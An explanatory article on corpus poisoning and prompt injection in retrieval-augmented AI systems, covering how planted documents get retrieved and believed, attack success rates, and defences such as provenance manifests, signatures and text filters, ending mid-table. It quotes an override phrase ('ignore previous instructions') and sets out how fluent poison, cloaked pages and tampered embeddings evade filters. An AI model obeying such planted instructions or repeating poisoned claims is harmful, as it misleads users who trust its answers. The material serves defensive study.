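# Screening untrusted documents and corroborating answers in retrieval-augmented AI systems

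## How documents reach an AI answer, and how false ones get in

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers each question from documents that the system fetches for it. Without those documents, the model can draw only on its training text, which stops at some date and leaves out private material such as a company's manuals. Fetching documents fills those gaps and lets a reader trace an answer to a source. Search engines that write summaries work this way, as do many customer-support assistants and in-house search tools.

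The same arrangement means that anyone who can get a document into the collection can influence the answer, even without access to the model. If the document is false and the system fetches it for a relevant question, the model may repeat the falsehood to a user who has no reason to doubt it. Security researchers call this corpus poisoning, where "corpus" means the stored documents.

### From source to answer

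Suppose a town library puts its Sunday opening hours on a web page, and a RAG system for local information collects the page. The system first cuts it into short chunks, because a whole document is often too long to compare usefully with a question. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested chunk sizes from 128 to 512 characters. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) split English Wikipedia into just over 21 million chunks of 100 words.

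Next, an embedding model turns each chunk into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts on similar subjects have embeddings that are close together. The system stores the embeddings in an index, a structure it can search quickly. The library's chunk sits there until someone asks when the library opens on Sunday.

When that question arrives, the system embeds it too and scores every chunk by how close the two lists of numbers are. The score of a text T for a question Q is Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(T)), where f_Q and f_T are the encoders for questions and texts (sometimes the same encoder) and Sim is a measure such as the cosine of the angle between the two lists. The system keeps the k highest-scoring chunks, called the top-k. Many systems then use a reranker, a slower model that reads the question together with each chunk and reorders the chunks. The chunks finally selected go into the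 language model's context, the text it works from when it writes the answer.

That score doesn't measure whether a chunk is accurate, so a chunk with the wrong opening hours gets about the same score as one with the right hours.

A defender can act at each stage. Before indexing, the operator can decide who may add documents, record where each one came from, and examine the text one document at a time or in groups. When a question arrives, the system can favour documents from trusted sources, limit how much a few documents can sway the answer, and compare the documents with one another. After the model drafts an answer, the system can check its claims, and the operator can trace a bad answer to the document behind it and delete that document.

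Research is spread unevenly across these stages. In *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sorted 64 attack papers and 56 defence papers by the stage at which each mainly acts. Forty-two of the attacks begin by putting something into the corpus, but only four of the defences work at that stage. Another 12 defences work at retrieval, 21 act on what the system has already retrieved, and the remaining 19 address the separate problem of keeping private documents private.

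### Two gates with one name

Papers in this field use "admission" for two different stages. Pathak and Sharma's *Coverage Is Not Containment* (2026) uses it for entry to the index. The defence it studies compares each new document with a set of sample queries and rejects any document that would be retrieved for too many of them. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026), by Sung, Zhou and colleagues, uses it for entry to the model's context for a single question. *SEEDS* (2026), a method for AI agents that search in several steps, likewise uses "evidence admission" for choosing which retrieved material enters the model's reasoning.

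Here "admission" means entry to the index, and admission screening is any check used to decide whether a document may enter. A use-time check is any check made after a question arrives, whether on the retrieved documents, their ranking or the drafted answer.

The distinction matters because the two kinds of check can use different information. Admission screening happens before anyone asks a question, and any document it lets through stays available for every later question. A use-time check adds time to every question, but it can use the question itself and the rival documents that the system fetched alongside the suspect one.

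### False instructions and false facts

A planted text can do harm through prompt injection, which gives the model instructions, or through semantic poisoning, which gives it fluent, ordinary statements whose only defect is that they are false or misleading.

*Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) gives an example of injection and one of poisoning. The paper studies the stored memory of an AI assistant, which works much like a document collection because the system saves notes from past conversations and retrieves them later. The injection example is an instruction to ignore previous instructions and print the first sentence of the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions. In the poisoning example, a user has 20 Spotify playlists, but a planted note, written like any other exchange between user and assistant, gives the number as 15.

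The injected text is a command addressed to the model, which a filter can recognise from its wording. The playlist note has no such wording, so a filter would need the user's actual number of playlists to catch it, and a system that already had that number would not need the note. This is the main reason filters that judge a document's wording do much better against hidden instructions than against plain false statements.

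Real attacks can combine false facts with embedded instructions, but defences usually target only one. *RAGuard* (2026), a layered defence, covers only what it calls factual corpus poisoning and explicitly excludes embedded instructions. A product that advertises protection against prompt injection may therefore not protect against a wrong number in a document.

### What the attacker can and cannot do

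In the usual threat model, or set of assumptions about the attacker, an outsider can add documents to the corpus but cannot alter the retriever, the model, the user's question or the genuine documents. Zou and colleagues also assume that the attacker cannot see the stored texts or query the model, but knows which questions to target. In one version of their experiment, the attacker can also read the retriever's parameters, because some deployed systems use retrievers that anyone can download.

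Attack papers mostly assume that the attacker can write to the collection. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, object that this is often unrealistic for proprietary or curated collections. They are right about a store of contracts that three employees maintain, but many collections are more open. Pathak and Sharma list wikis, forums, crawled web pages, user uploads and customer-support tickets as channels that continuously feed deployed systems, and a stranger can write to any of them. Public pages also expose assistants that search the live web, a case with its own difficulties for attacker and defender. Whether the threat model applies to a given RAG system therefore depends on which of the channels into its index an outsider can write to.

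### Retrieved and believed

Zou and colleagues derive two conditions that a planted text must meet for an attack to succeed. It must rank in the top-k for the target question (the retrieval condition), and the model, given the text as context, must produce the attacker's answer (the generation condition). Zhang and colleagues similarly express the chance of success as the chance that the planted text reaches the model multiplied by the chance that the model then repeats its claim.

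The comparison attacks in *PoisonedRAG* rarely succeeded when one factor was close to zero. Zou and colleagues tested them on Natural Questions, a standard question set with a Wikipedia corpus. When they planted texts containing only the target question, those texts filled all top five retrieval results, but the system gave the attacker's answer only 3% of the time because the texts contained no claims. Texts tuned only to make the model give a particular answer were never retrieved and succeeded 2% of the time.

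A third comparison should worry defenders more, because it suggests that a false passage on the right subject can succeed without technical skill. It used plain false passages with nothing added to help them rank. On Natural Questions, these made up about half of the top five retrieved passages and succeeded for 69% of the questions. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one article, they made up nearly all of the top five and succeeded for every question.

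Defenders can target each condition. Use-time checks can lower a planted text's rank or reduce its influence on the model after it has ranked, and either step shrinks the product.

### The result that started the field

In the attack by Zou and colleagues, each planted text meets both conditions because one part matches the question and another states the false answer. They planted five texts for each target question in collections of 2.7 million, 5.2 million and 8.8 million texts. With Google's PaLM 2 as the answering model, the system gave the attacker's answer to 97%, 99% and 91% of the target questions, even though the attacker knew nothing about the retriever. With seven other models of that period, the rate was between 88% and 98%. The filters the paper tested, including ones for odd wording and exact duplicates, helped little.

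Those figures come from questions with one short factual answer, 100 per collection. The system retrieved five texts per question and the attacker had planted five, so on Natural Questions 96% of the retrieved texts were false. The 97% success rate was therefore measured when the model had almost no genuine text to use. When the system retrieved more than five texts, some were genuine and the success rate fell.

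Later work showed that chunking and reranking block most attempts at the original attack, but that a redesigned attack can get past them. Nie and colleagues reran the original attack on Natural Questions with newer models, and it succeeded 86% to 93% of the time in the simple set-up. When they added chunking and a reranker, as production systems commonly have, the success rate fell to between 12% and 15%, because chunking split up the planted texts and the reranker ranked passages that answer the question on their own higher. They then redesigned the attack with those stages in mind, and its success rate stayed above 88% in the same comparison.

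### How to measure an attack and a defence

An invented example is enough to define the measures. A help-desk assistant retrieves five documents per question from a corpus of 10,000 genuine ones, and it answers 80 of a tester's 100 questions correctly. The tester then plants two false documents for each question, 200 in all, and the assistant retrieves both of them every time. It now answers 48 questions correctly, gives the planted answer to 30, and either declines to answer or makes a different mistake on the other 22. Separately, the tester runs an admission filter over the whole corpus, and the filter flags 150 of the planted documents and 100 of the genuine ones.

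| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Poison fraction | Share of the retrieved top-k that the attacker planted | 2 of 5 = 40% |
| Attack success rate | Share of targeted questions on which the system gives the attacker's answer | 30 of 100 = 30% |
| Utility retained | Accuracy under attack as a share of accuracy without attack | 48 ÷ 80 = 60% |
| Recall | Share of bad documents that the filter catches | 150 of 200 = 75% |
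| False positive rate | Share of good documents that the filter wrongly flags | 100 of 10,000 = 1% |

The poison fraction, which is the attacker's share of the retrieved documents, can be much larger than the attacker's share of the whole corpus. In one experiment by Sung and colleagues, five planted documents made up 0.10% of a scientific corpus but filled half of the top ten results for the question they targeted.

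Most papers report attack success rate, which does not count the 22 questions in the example that went wrong in some other way, although those answers are no more useful to the user. Karunanidhi therefore argues for measuring utility retained. He planted three false notes for each of 120 questions. These notes made up 1.2% of the stored memory but 20% of the retrieved notes, and accuracy fell from 0.850 to 0.300, so the memory retained 35% of its utility. Only part of that loss came from the model adopting the false answer.

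Recall means little without the false positive rate, because a filter that flags every document has perfect recall. When poisoned documents are rare, even a low false positive rate can mean that most of the flagged documents are good. If the tester had planted two documents instead of 200, the same filter would have caught one or both and still flagged 100 good ones.

Success rates from different papers are not directly comparable either. Xu and colleagues point out that the papers differ in the attacker's goal and knowledge, and in how many documents the attacker may plant.

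### Why some poison gets in

No admission filter with a tolerable false positive rate will stop every planted document. If a filter has a 90% chance of catching each one, independently of the others, an attacker who submits ten has a 65% chance of getting at least one past it (1 − 0.9¹⁰). One can be enough to reach the model. On the same scientific corpus, Sung and colleagues found that a single document containing the full text of the question always ranked in the top ten.

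A detection rate of nine in ten is also optimistic for falsehoods written in ordinary prose. The screening pipeline that Karunanidhi tested rejected none of his 360 planted notes. Pathak and Sharma trained classifiers to recognise groups of documents planted together around one question. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best classifier caught 4.2% of these groups, because they closely resemble honest uploads on a narrow subject. An adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and adjusts to it, can reduce recall further.

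Stricter settings also reject genuine documents, so they do not solve this. Sung and colleagues tried a rule that rejects any retrieved document repeating too many of the question's words. It removes texts that copy the question, but it can also sharply reduce how much useful evidence the system finds, since a document that answers a question tends to share its vocabulary. Closing every outside channel would be more reliable, but the system would lose the fresh outside information that retrieval is meant to provide.

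Karunanidhi therefore assumes that an attacker will get false content stored, and gives the defender the task of keeping the system useful despite it. Fewer planted documents in the context usually do less harm. When Zou and colleagues varied how many of the five retrieved texts were false, attack success rose with the number and became very high once false texts were the majority. In Karunanidhi's test, however, a minority of three false notes in fifteen was enough to destroy most of the memory's value.

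## Deciding who may add documents and recording where each came from

A false note about the library's Sunday hours can read just like a true one, but it did not come from the library. The operator can therefore check a document's provenance, the record of where it came from and how it arrived, which doesn't depend on how well the attacker writes. *RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) compares this task to protecting a software supply chain, where a buyer verifies who built a program and whether anyone altered it on the way.

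### The admission procedure

The operator starts with a list of approved sources and a manifest, a record of each approved document's name, source and hash. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file's contents. Changing one character of the file changes the hash, and with a standard method such as SHA-256, nobody knows how to make a different file with the same hash. When a document arrives, the system computes its hash and looks for it in the manifest. A match shows that the file is identical to one the operator approved, though the operator may have been wrong to approve it.

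A manifest suits files that the operator already holds. For documents that keep arriving, publishers can attach a signed attestation. Patil's version has six fields:

A(d) = ⟨h, s, τ, k, t, σ⟩

Here h is the hash of document d, s names the source, τ is a trust score for that source, k identifies the signing key, t is the time and σ is the signature. The publisher signs with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed this text under this source name. That person may have stolen the key, and even its rightful owner may be mistaken or dishonest. Patil's signature covers h, s and t but not τ, so a system using this format should look up the trust score in its own list and ignore any score sent with the document.

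The operator also has to control who can write to the index. Each person or program with that right should have a separate account, and the system should log what each account adds. The log shows which account added a bad document, though not necessarily who was using it. *Signed but Steerable* (Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, 2026) describes a stricter arrangement for signed update packages. One key is enough to add text, but changing existing text takes signatures from several editors, so a thief with one key can only add text.

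Everything else goes into quarantine, a store that the retriever cannot search, until someone confirms the document with its supposed publisher or rejects it. Many documents may end up there, since most government documents, for example, still carry no signature. Patil would admit some unsigned documents on weaker evidence and cap their trust score. The cap is 0.5 if the system fetched the document from the publisher's address over an encrypted connection, 0.6 if it recorded a hash on arrival, and 0.8 after a cross-check against several official sources. Only a document with a full attestation can score 1.0. The retriever can then use these scores when ranking documents. Where a wrong answer could injure someone, keeping unsigned documents in quarantine is safer.

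None of these steps tests whether a document is true. If a tax agency signs a page containing last year's figure, the page passes all of them.

### A valid signature on the wrong embedding

Even when the right publisher has signed a document, its embeddings may not match its text, and retrieval depends directly on the embeddings. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis study small offline devices that receive text and ready-made embeddings in one signed package. Publishers include the embeddings because computing them on the device is slow. A Raspberry Pi 5 took about 29 minutes to embed 950 passages. The signature covers both parts, but it doesn't show that the embeddings came from the text. Someone who controls the publishing process can therefore pair harmless text with embeddings that rank the wrong passage first, and reading the text won't reveal the problem.

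The device could recompute the embeddings and compare them, but different machines give slightly different numbers, so the check has to allow some tolerance. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis derive when an attacker can exploit that tolerance. For a question q, let θ_g be the angle between the question's embedding and that of the right passage, and θ_c the angle to the nearest wrong one. The margin is m(q) = θ_c − θ_g. If the check lets an embedding move by an angle α, an attacker can put the wrong passage first whenever m(q) < α. If the right passage is at 40 degrees and the nearest wrong one at 43, the margin is 3 degrees, so a tolerance of 4 degrees is enough for the attack.

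Real margins were small. Among questions for which the right passage originally ranked first, a tolerance based on the difference between two common number formats left 98% to 100% open to attack. On the Raspberry Pi, an attack within that tolerance cut correct answers from 75% to 39%.

An operator with a server can avoid the problem by discarding supplied embeddings and computing new ones from the approved text. For compressed indexes, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis compare the stored codes with codes the verifier computes, then keep the verifier's codes. This check accepted every honest embedding in their samples on three kinds of hardware.

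### What official guidance and vendors provide

Official advice is less specific than this procedure. In *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, tells operators to accept data only from trusted and verified sources. It also recommends access controls on the index and regular audits for hidden codes and poisoning. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* reports that the 2026 edition of OWASP's list keeps all ten risk categories from 2025, including vector and embedding weaknesses.

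NIST, the US standards agency, is still writing its AI-specific advice. The project page for NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2025) describes plans to adapt the agency's general security controls into sets for AI, called overlays. US agencies now call AI "Super Intelligence" under an executive order. The page lists no finished overlays. In an outline, NIST (2026) includes a volume on generative AI and expects to complete the series in 2027 if resources allow. In the meantime, Patil has made his own mapping of RAGShield to 15 existing NIST controls, including one on approving changes.

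*Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four AI vendors it examined offers cryptographic provenance for retrieval collections. Amazon's service returns source links with retrieved text, and Google's generates citations, but both can point to a planted document. Research is also limited. Only two of the defences that Xu and colleagues surveyed deal mainly with admission and provenance.

### A manifest for building regulations

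*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026), a master's thesis on UK building regulations, contains the most detailed test of a manifest. It uses LightRAG, an open-source system that retrieves text chunks and also builds a knowledge graph. During indexing, a language model extracts entities (such as a type of staircase) and the relations between them from each chunk, then writes descriptions of both. When a user asks a question, LightRAG adds the relevant descriptions to the model's context along with the retrieved chunks.

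He indexed two official volumes, which gave 850 chunks, 12,113 entities and 22,751 relations. He also wrote 150 questions with checkable answers, many of them measurements such as a minimum stair width, and registered the hypotheses before running any attack. An attack counted as successful only if the answer omitted the correct value, contained the attacker's value and was not a refusal. With five planted passages per question, an attack on chunk retrieval succeeded on 33 of the 150 questions. An attack on graph relations succeeded on 22.

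The thesis then tested three defences, separately and in every combination, against the graph attack. The system answered 72 poisoned questions and 78 untouched ones, three times each. The provenance filter gave a chunk a trust score of 2 if its document was in the manifest with a matching hash, and −1 otherwise. This difference in scores pushed planted chunks out of the context.

With the filter alone, attack success fell from 15.7% to 2.3%, and accuracy on the poisoned questions rose from 42% to 86%. Accuracy on the untouched questions did not fall. In one defended run that He examined closely, none of the 2,876 chunks that reached the model came from the 360 planted documents.

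The other defences did much worse. Comparing the graph's numbers with a table of official values had no measurable effect. Checking each sentence of the answer against its cited text lowered attack success mostly because the system often refused to answer. Configurations with that check refused 69% to 80% of the poisoned questions and lost 58 to 74 percentage points of accuracy on the untouched ones.

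These results come from one system, one language model and a small curated collection, and He did not test the defences against the chunk attack. The filter's small loss of accuracy on clean questions also depended on its design. A variant whose test for unusual chunks followed a different path through the graph lost 32 points of accuracy on those questions.

### Why admission has to come before indexing

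The filter kept every planted chunk out of the context, but 5 of the 216 answers to poisoned questions gave the attacker's value. None of the five cited a planted chunk. To find out how the value had reached the answers, He captured the full context for two such questions from a later run, three times each. In all six captures, the false claim appeared in the graph descriptions but not in the chunks.

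The filter acts after a question arrives, but by then the language model has already copied the planted document's claim into the graph. LightRAG merges descriptions from several documents without recording which document supplied which part. Removing the chunk therefore leaves the claim in the graph, where a later filter cannot trace it to its source. If the operator rejects the document before indexing, the model never copies its claim. The same reasoning applies to any summary that a system writes while indexing.

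A graph needs a further check even when every document is genuine, because the model that builds it can misread them. *PAGR* (2026), a proposed design for graph-based retrieval, distinguishes what a passage states from what a model extracts from it. It treats each extracted fact as a hypothesis until it is confirmed by other means, such as a check against the passage or a human reviewer. It also proposes reporting how often that check is wrong.

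Operators can limit the damage from admitting a bad document by storing the source documents with each graph description. They could then apply Patil's rule, which gives text assembled from several documents the lowest trust level among them. A description with one unapproved source would count as unapproved, although Patil did not test the rule on a graph.

### Forged and genuine amendments

Strict admission keeps out genuine new documents as well as forged ones, a drawback that is not apparent when the collection is fixed. Building regulations, for example, change by amendment, and a new amendment is not in the manifest on the day it appears, so checking the manifest cannot distinguish it from a forgery.

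He planted fabricated 2026 amendment notices for three provisions. All 18 answers repeated the false value and stated that the amendment had replaced the original rule. One notice changed the minimum width of a staircase from 800 mm to 900 mm, and a typical answer gave 800 mm as the 2019 figure and 900 mm as the current one. The automatic scoring marked many of these answers correct because they also contained the true value.

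In a separate experiment, He wrote 20 questions that depended on a genuine 2026 amendment to the fire-safety guidance. The provenance filter was on throughout.

| State of the genuine amendment | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Not in the index | 3 of 20 |
| In the index but not in the manifest | 17 of 20 |
| In the index and in the manifest | 16 of 20 |

Leaving the amendment out of the manifest did no apparent harm because its content still got past the filter through the graph descriptions, as the poison had. He found the amendment's distinctive wording in those descriptions for 14 of the 16 questions where such wording could be traced, and never in the chunks. When the amendment was not in the index, its wording appeared in none of the 48 contexts He captured. Strict admission before indexing would have the same effect, and the assistant would get about 3 of the 20 questions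 right until someone registered the amendment.

The operator can't tell which amendment is genuine from the manifest, or from the text if the forgery is good. Someone has to obtain the amendment from the issuing body through a channel the attacker does not control, or verify the body's signature. The main drawback of strict admission is the delay before that happens, so official amendments should go to the front of the quarantine queue.

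A system can admit the right document and still be wrong about when it applies. Even with no attacker, He's system presented a rule as current before it took effect for one of five questions in each of two larger collections. The entry for an amendment should therefore include its edition and effective date, and He recommends that answers state both.

### RAGShield and insiders with valid credentials

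An employee with a valid signing key can pass every source check. Patil designed RAGShield, a framework for government question-answering systems, partly with this attacker in mind. It has five layers:

- **Entry:** the system checks each document's attestation. It also strips hidden text, which a human reviewer would not see but the model would read, and blocks a document if more than 20% of its content is hidden.
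- **Retrieval:** the retriever takes the source's trust score into account in ranking.
- **Tracking:** trust labels follow the text through the system, and three extra checks look for false documents from insiders.
- **Generation:** the model receives the source and trust level of each passage and includes them in its citations.
- **Audit:** the system serves, flags or blocks the answer and keeps a log.

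Patil tested the first three layers on 500 Wikipedia passages with 63 attack documents and 200 questions. The table gives attack success rates.

| Attacker | No defence | Entry checks only | First three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider without a signature | 13.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Outsider with a forged signature | 8.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Hidden text in a signed document | 8.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Insider with a valid signature | 8.0% | 8.0% | 0% |
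| Insider who knows the defence | 11.0% | 11.0% | 0% |

The entry checks did nothing against insiders, so the claim that insiders can be stopped depends on the three extra checks. Each compares the embedding of a new document with those of existing ones. The contradiction check flags a document whose similarity to an authoritative one is between 0.55 and 0.92, which means the two share a subject but are not near-copies. Another check flags a document with too few close neighbours to corroborate it, and the last flags one whose embedding is far from the average for its topic.

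These checks measure subject matter, which is a poor stand-in for truth. A genuine change to tax guidance would also cover the same subject as the old guidance without copying it, so the contradiction check could flag it too. Patil reports no false positives, but the test set contained no genuine policy changes, so He's amendment problem remains open. An insider could also copy an official document and change one number. In another of Patil's experiments, passages altered this way had an average similarity of 0.9964 to the originals, well above the contradiction check's upper limit.

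The extra checks also assume that the existing collection is clean. When Patil poisoned 5% of it beforehand, attack success rose to 5.7%, and at 10% it reached 12.9%. The study simulated the signatures and the competing defences, so its attack success rates of zero are better treated as a demonstration of the design than as what to expect in a working system.

Patil supports the framework with two formulas, one of which limits an outsider's success rate to at most (1 − p) times the undefended rate, where p is the share of the collection with valid attestations. This is convincing when p is 1, because no unsigned document can enter. With partial coverage it is doubtful, because an attacker needs only a few well-placed documents, as the experiment by Sung and colleagues showed. An operator who has signed 90% of the documents but still accepts unsigned ones should not expect 90% fewer successful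 attacks.

The other formula concerns insiders:

P_defence = D_content + (1 − D_content) × P_forensic

D_content is the chance that the extra checks catch the document, and P_forensic is the chance of later identifying the culprit from the log. If the checks catch 60% of an insider's documents and half of the rest can be traced to the insider from the log, the formula gives 80%. But the 40% that the checks missed still got in, and users may have acted on them before anyone read the log.

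### Documents that change after the check

RAGShield did not always stop an insider who altered documents already in the collection. Patil replaced 20 existing passages with copies that each had one number changed, and the attack succeeded 17.5% of the time. RAGShield's insider checks run only on new documents, so they never examined the altered ones.

Patil proposes, but did not test, recording every document's hash at deployment, regularly comparing documents with their authoritative sources, and requiring a new attestation for any change. Recomputing a stored document's hash would expose even a one-digit edit. But an insider who can edit both the document and the manifest of hashes can replace the old hash to match the edit, so documents and manifest need separate access rights. Requiring several editors to sign each change, as in the update packages that Feretzakis and Papaspyridis describe,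 makes it harder for one person to alter both.

The owner of a live web page can change it without access to the operator's system. If the system fetches a page again for indexing after a reviewer has approved it, the indexed text may differ from what the reviewer read. A website can also recognise a crawler by its name or network address and send it a different page from the one a person sees in a browser, so a reviewer might approve a harmless page while the crawler collects a false one.

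If the crawler saves a copy of each page it receives, the reviewer can check the same copy that the system indexes. Fetching the page again from an unrelated IP address with an ordinary browser's user agent can reveal that the site serves crawlers different content. A mismatch is a reason to quarantine the page, but it doesn't prove an attack, since legitimate sites also vary their pages by country or device.

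Snapshots go out of date, so the system should fetch the page again on a schedule and compare hashes. It should hash only the main text, because advertisements and date stamps would otherwise change the hash on every visit. If the text has changed, the new version goes into quarantine, and the old snapshot can stay in use while someone decides whether the change was a correction or tampering, since the hash can't distinguish the two.

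If nobody makes that decision, an expiry date limits how long the old snapshot can stay in use. Opening hours might need renewal every month, while a regulation's entry should expire when its replacement takes effect. Old versions still have valid signatures, so the system must also refuse them if someone submits them again. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis handle this with version numbers that can only increase, so a device that has installed version 8 of a package will not accept version 7.

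## Screening the text of each document

The operator can still examine the text of an unsigned document from an outside channel. Text filters do this automatically, one document at a time. Each filter checks for a property that poisoned documents may have, such as garbled wording or a command addressed to the model, so it misses false documents that lack that property.

Most of these filters need only the document, so an operator can run them before indexing or after retrieval. A filter for word overlap also needs the user's question, so it can only run after retrieval.

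### Unusual wording and exact copies

Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a language model. The model goes through the text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns each token a probability based on the tokens before it. For n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log pᵢ)

Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. If the model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20, equivalent to a choice among 20 equally likely tokens each time. Garbled text scores much higher. A perplexity filter rejects documents above some threshold, such as the score that only 1% of clean documents exceed. It is suited to catching attackers who choose words for their effect on the retriever, because this tends to produce strings that nobody would write.

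Duplicate removal is meant to stop an attacker who plants the same text many times. The simplest version compares hashes and so finds only exact copies. Other versions compare embeddings to find near-copies.

Zou and colleagues tested a perplexity filter and exact duplicate removal against their own attack. They also tested two defences that do not screen the documents. One rewords the user's question before retrieval, in case the planted texts match only the original wording. The other retrieves more texts, so that five planted ones cannot fill the context. Where the table gives three figures, they are for Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO, a set of web search questions.

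| Defence | Attack success without it | Attack success with it |
|---|---|---|
| Removing exact duplicates | 97%, 99%, 91% | 97%, 99%, 91% |
| Rewording the question | 97%, 99%, 91% | 87%, 93%, 79% |
| Retrieving 50 texts instead of 5 | 99% (HotpotQA) | 41% (HotpotQA) |
| Perplexity threshold | Not measured | Not measured, but a threshold that caught most poisoned texts also flagged a large share of clean ones |

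Removing duplicates had no effect because GPT-4 had written each false passage separately, and no two were identical. Filtering by perplexity had little effect because each planted text was an ordinary question followed by GPT-4's fluent prose.

These results are dated, and percentages measured with PaLM 2 are weak evidence about current systems. The paper also leaves unclear which model calculated perplexity. It names cl100k_base, but that is a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens and doesn't assign them probabilities.

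In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) later reached the same conclusion using a perplexity filter based on a real language model, OpenAI's early GPT-2. With the threshold set at the 99th percentile of clean documents, the filter missed all the original poisoned Natural Questions passages. It missed only 6% of the medical passages that Kumar and Sahaym generated from the same attack template. Perplexity can therefore catch some fluent poison, but this depends on the collection and on the model the attacker chooses to write the false text.

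More recent attacks are even harder for perplexity filters to detect. *VerTox* (Huang, Datla and colleagues, 2026) trained small language models to write false passages that outrank genuine ones. The training rewarded a passage for ranking well and for contradicting the genuine passage, and penalised it for copying the question. On two standard search test sets, the passages had average perplexities between 12 and 32, depending on the model, compared with about 6,080 for an older attack that swaps individual words. Passages from an ordinary model that was only prompted to write false text averaged 16.

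In a small RAG test with 100 questions, the VerTox passages cut accuracy from 70% to about 30%. Huang and colleagues describe the passages as difficult to detect, but they did not test any defence against them. They base the description on the passages' low perplexity and on a readability score only 0.3 points worse than that of genuine passages, compared with 7.0 points worse for the word-swapping attack. This is good evidence that a perplexity threshold would fail, but it doesn't show how well other filters would work.

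### Test sets that make detection easy

Many published filters look more effective than they are because researchers tested them on poisoned texts that were easy to detect. Zou and colleagues, for example, began each planted text with a copy of the question, which a filter can easily find. Of the 21 defence evaluations that Kumar and Sahaym surveyed, at least 8 used poisoned texts containing the question, and another 5 used poisoned texts with a different giveaway, such as repetition or unusual length. In one of these, the poisoned texts had 119 to 162 words and the clean ones all had 100, so word count alone could separate them almost perfectly.

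To measure how much the copied question matters, Kumar and Sahaym deleted only that question from the original passages. The retriever still found 93% of the passages for their target questions. They then tested their own version of a filter by Cheng and colleagues, which compares the predictability of a chunk's two halves and checks the chunk's similarity to the question. Without the copied question, the filter's miss rate rose from 19% to 76%. Other researchers have seen filters fail in the same way, including in a test of TriShieldRAG, a layered defence.

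Reported results can also hide a filter's failure. Researchers often report AUROC, the chance that a filter gives a randomly chosen poisoned text a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect filter gives 1. But a filter in use has to accept or reject each document at a fixed threshold, and AUROC doesn't measure how well it does at that threshold.

Kumar and Sahaym show the difference with a detector they trained. They padded poisoned medical texts with filler until they were as long as the clean ones. The detector's AUROC was still high, at 0.953, but it missed 98.6% of the poisoned texts at its set threshold. The poisoned texts still mostly scored higher than the clean ones, but nearly all had dropped below the threshold. Lowering the threshold to allow a 5% false positive rate reduced the misses to 32%.

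A useful test result gives the miss rate and the false positive rate at the same threshold. Twelve of the 21 evaluations gave no false positive rate for the threshold they used, so readers can't tell how many honest documents those filters would have rejected. Kumar and Sahaym do not recommend their own detector, because an attacker who knew how it worked got 97.7% of poisoned documents past it.

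### Word overlap with the question

A filter can also look directly for copied questions. Sung and colleagues tested their overlap rule at several strictness levels and measured what it cost when there was no attack. For a question q and a document d, the overlap score is:

C(q, d) = total weight of the question's words found in d ÷ total weight of all the question's words

Each word counts once, and rarer words have more weight. Very common words such as "the" don't count. A document containing all the remaining words scores 1. The rule rejects a document when its score C(q, d) ≥ τ. The tested values of τ were 0.25, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70, 0.85 and 0.95. The system retrieves 50 candidates and works down the ranked list until ten have passed.

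The test used two collections, SciFact (5,183 scientific documents) and NFCorpus (3,633 medical and nutrition documents), with five planted documents per question. When those documents contained the whole question, a threshold of 0.95 kept all of them out of the top ten in both collections. Sung and colleagues note that this is unsurprising because the rule targets that attack.

An attacker can respond by copying only some of the question's words. The next table covers planted documents that contained four words from the question. Exposure is the share of questions for which at least one of these documents reached the top ten. Ranking quality is nDCG@10, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when relevant documents are near the top. The clean figures come from the same collections without the planted documents.

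| Measure | SciFact | NFCorpus |
|---|---|---|
| Clean ranking quality, no filter | 0.465 | 0.267 |
| Clean ranking quality, threshold 0.95 | 0.440 | 0.134 |
| Clean ranking quality, threshold 0.40 | 0.082 | 0.065 |
| Poison exposure, threshold 0.95 | 78.0% | 22.3% |
| Poison exposure, threshold 0.40 | 5.3% | 0.3% |

At a setting of 0.40, the rule blocked nearly all the poison, but it also cut clean ranking quality, which reflects how well the system finds good documents, by 82% on SciFact and 76% on NFCorpus. At the more lenient setting of 0.95, SciFact lost only 5% of its ranking quality, but most of the attacks got through. NFCorpus still lost half.

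The difference between the collections probably comes from the length of their questions. An NFCorpus question has about 2.5 usable words on average, compared with 8.3 in SciFact. If a question has only two usable words, any document containing both scores 1, and a good answer is likely to contain both. An overlap rule is therefore a poor choice for a search box where people type two or three words. For longer questions, a high threshold is an easy way to stop crude copying, but it stops little else.

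### Filters for hidden instructions

The simplest filter for prompt injection uses pattern rules to search for fixed phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions". Another option is a classifier trained on labelled examples of attacks and harmless text. An operator can also use a general language model as a judge by describing the attack to it and asking whether each document contains it.

Karunanidhi compared these approaches with the four-stage pipeline in his own memory system, Aegis. The pipeline checks a text's length and format, searches for secrets such as passwords and access keys, applies pattern rules, and then sends suspicious or untrusted text to a language model. One set of test attacks used direct commands, and the other used indirect injection, where the command arrives inside material that an AI agent fetches with a tool. He measured the false positive rates on 339 harmless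 sentences that contain trigger words typical of attacks.

| Filter | Recall, direct | Recall, indirect | False positives on trigger-word text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic pattern rules | 14.4% | 0% | 1.5% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 (classifier) | 22.8% | 0% | 6.5% |
| ProtectAI DeBERTa v2 (classifier) | 41.4% | 66.0% | 42.8% |
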